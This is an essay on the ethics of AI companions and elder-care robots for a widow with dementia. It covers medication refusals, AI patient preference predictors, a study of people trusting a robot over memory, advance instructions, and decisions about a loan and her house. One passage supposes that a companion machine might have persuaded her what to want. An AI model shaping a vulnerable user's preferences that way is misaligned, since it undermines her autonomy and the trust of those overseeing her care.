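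The main problem for the widow is that Anderson and Anderson assume an adult patient who is competent to decide. While she understands what she is refusing, it is fairly clear what respecting her autonomy means. But if she refuses a tablet because she thinks it is still yesterday, the scores don't show whether telling the nurse overrides her choice or corrects a misunderstanding.

In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) suggest that when a patient refuses medicine, the robot could accept the refusal if it is a painkiller, but alert a carer after several reminders if missing the dose might be fatal. They also suggest that if dementia leaves a patient unable to make decisions, the robot should perhaps always put well-being before autonomy. That "always" is hard to reconcile with judging capacity one decision at a time, because a woman with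 dementia may still know that a tablet makes her feel sick.

The method is even harder to apply to money. A doctor can estimate how much pain a missed tablet will cause, but nobody can look up the harm in giving 2,000 pounds to a church. Whoever assigns that harm a number has already made most of the decision. Anderson and Anderson say that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Their rule implies that the robot shouldn't make decisions about the loan or the house.

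### Predicting what she would have wanted

People who decide for a patient often try to work out what she would have chosen, an approach called substituted judgment. The alternative is to choose what is best for her overall. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that neither is easy, because most people leave no instructions, and existing instructions often don't cover the situation that arises.

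Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases. The best-known review, by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler in 2006, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their relatives tried to predict the answers. The relatives were right 68% of the time. Many of the questions offered only two answers, and random guessing would have been right about half the time on those.

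In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what an incapacitated patient wants from the preferences of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes the large surveys it would need, covering people's age, education, religion, health, values and choices in imagined medical situations. Shalowitz and colleagues had tried a much cruder method in 2007. They assumed that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. This rule was right about 78% of the time, roughly the same as relatives in the same situations. So a machine might predict a patient's wishes as well as the family does, even with no information about that patient, at least on questions where most people want the same thing.

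Many critics find that disturbing. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) restates their objection that a patient's own values should guide her treatment, not correlations with her race, age or income. To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would further train a language model on what one person has written and chosen, so that it could imitate her preferences. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), their reply to critics, calls this a kind of "digital psychological twin" and argues that the objections are no reason to abandon it. But it is still a proposal, and there seems to be no accuracy figure to compare with the 68% for relatives.

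*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Even a perfect prediction would help only with the factual question. A pollster who knows exactly how a woman would vote still can't vote for her, because voting, like choosing where to live, is something she does herself.

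The objection is much weaker once the widow can't choose, since a daughter who guesses correctly isn't exercising her mother's autonomy either. The fair comparison is then between the daughter's guess and a machine's. The widow could also have exercised her autonomy earlier, by saying whether she wanted anyone to consult a predictor and how much weight to give it.

A companion machine would have plenty of material for such a model, but some of it might reflect what the machine had persuaded the widow to want. The model should therefore also learn from her old letters and the choices she made before the machine arrived.

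She could also test it while she still has capacity, by having it predict 40 of her decisions before she makes them. If it got 30 right, its true accuracy on similar decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. She would learn little from testing it on tariffs and birthday presents about how well it could predict her wishes for the house.

### When the machine contradicts her memory

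Well before anyone needs a prediction, a machine may start telling its user that she has misremembered something. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online (average age 41) a video in which a family healthcare robot says it is four o'clock and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers that the medicine is due at five. Participants said what they would do in the user's place.

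The researchers made four versions of the video. In two, the robot answered the user's doubts with details from its records, which mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account, and in the other two it just repeated the time. They also varied how sociable the robot was. It either gave only the necessary information or also greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured.

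In all, 113 people (64%) would have taken the medicine when the robot said and 53 (30%) when the user remembered. One would not have taken it, and nine gave other answers. Neither the explanation nor the sociable manner made a statistically significant difference to these choices. The explanation did change whom people blamed, however:

| Most likely reason for the conflict | Robot gave no explanation | Robot gave details |
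|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| A fault in the robot | 20% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues see a tendency to trust the robot too much. Following it was reasonable for people who thought the user had forgotten, since a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory. Better evidence of too much trust is that 28 of the 70 people (40%) who blamed a fault in the robot or interference by somebody else would still have followed it. But they were judging a stranger's memory from a video, and may trust their own more.

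The widow has less reason than most people to trust her memory, and the nephew's trick exploits this. The machine could tell her where the claim about her promise came from, for example that her nephew mentioned it on Tuesday while she was in the garden. Judging by the table, these details would make her more likely to suspect him, but not necessarily less likely to pay. The machine should therefore hold any payment that depends on a promise she doesn't remember until someone other than the nephew has checked it.

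Someone could also use false records against her. A relative could secretly change her appointments, then show a doctor the machine's log of the ones she missed to make her look more confused than she is. Anyone who uses such a log to assess her capacity should find out who was able to edit it.

### Instructions from an earlier self

The widow could avoid some guesswork by giving the machine instructions now. She might write that it should keep paying the household bills, never lend money to relatives, and help sell the house if she can no longer live there safely. Her wishes may change, though. Three years later, she might no longer understand the risks of living alone, but cry whenever anyone mentions moving.

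Philosophers have argued over a similar case for decades. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy, and supposed that she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. He thought others should respect that refusal, because people have an interest in how their lives go as a whole and Margo had judged hers while she could. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people often can't foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that the patient still has interests now.

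Some people even doubt that someone with severe dementia is still the person who wrote the instructions. They assume that memory makes someone the same person over time. Deusdad discusses writers who emphasise relationships instead. On their account, the woman who cries about moving is still the widow who wrote the instructions, because she has the same daughter and neighbours, so the instructions and the tears belong to the same person.

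Under English law, a valid advance refusal of medical treatment binds doctors, but it stops being valid if the patient later does something clearly inconsistent with it. No equivalent rule makes an advance instruction to sell a house binding. Whoever decides for the person must still consider a written instruction as evidence of their wishes, and the person can put more formal instructions in a power of attorney.

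It makes sense for a machine to distinguish instructions to wait from instructions to act. If the widow has told it to hold large payments to strangers for three days, it should do so even if a caller persuades her to demand immediate payment. If the payment turns out to be genuine, she has lost very little. But if she has told it to arrange the sale of her house and later objects, it should stop, even if she no longer has the capacity to make that decision. She might then lose a place in the care home she once chose, but a person with legal authority could still decide to go ahead with the sale after talking to her.

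The instructions should also depend on things the machine can count, as in "If I miss three bills in a row, tell my daughter." An instruction that begins "If I can no longer cope" would leave the machine to judge when its own powers begin. Because instructions go out of date, the widow should read them through once a year with someone she trusts, while she can still change them.

### The loan and the house

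If the nephew asks for the loan again, somebody should first help the widow decide for herself, at a time of day when she is thinking clearly and he isn't there. The machine could show her in large print how much money she would have left, and she could explain the loan in her own words to her daughter or a friend. If she understands that she may never get the money back and still wants to lend it, she may do so even if others disagree.

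If she can't weigh the loan even with this help, nobody has to decide for her, because her nephew can ask a bank and she will not go without anything. A predicted 80% chance that she would say yes wouldn't change this, since a refusal can be reversed later and a loan may not be. Refusing would be a real loss if she had always been generous to him. If giving to him matters to her, she could give him some money now, while she can enjoy doing it.

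The house is different because doing nothing may also harm her. If she keeps falling and can't get help at night, the people around her have to act, but they can often delay the sale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a care home costs 1,200 pounds a week, her pension covers 300 and she has 45,000 pounds in savings. Her savings would last 50 weeks, so she could stay in the home for a month, go back to her own house if she hated it, and let the house later if she decided to remain.

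If a woman lacks the capacity to decide whether to sell her house, the person who holds her power of attorney or a court has to decide, not the machine. The machine could give them a record of what she has said about the house over the years, with the dates, who else was in the room, and what it had said to her just before. They should also see the remarks that count against selling, and ask her again.
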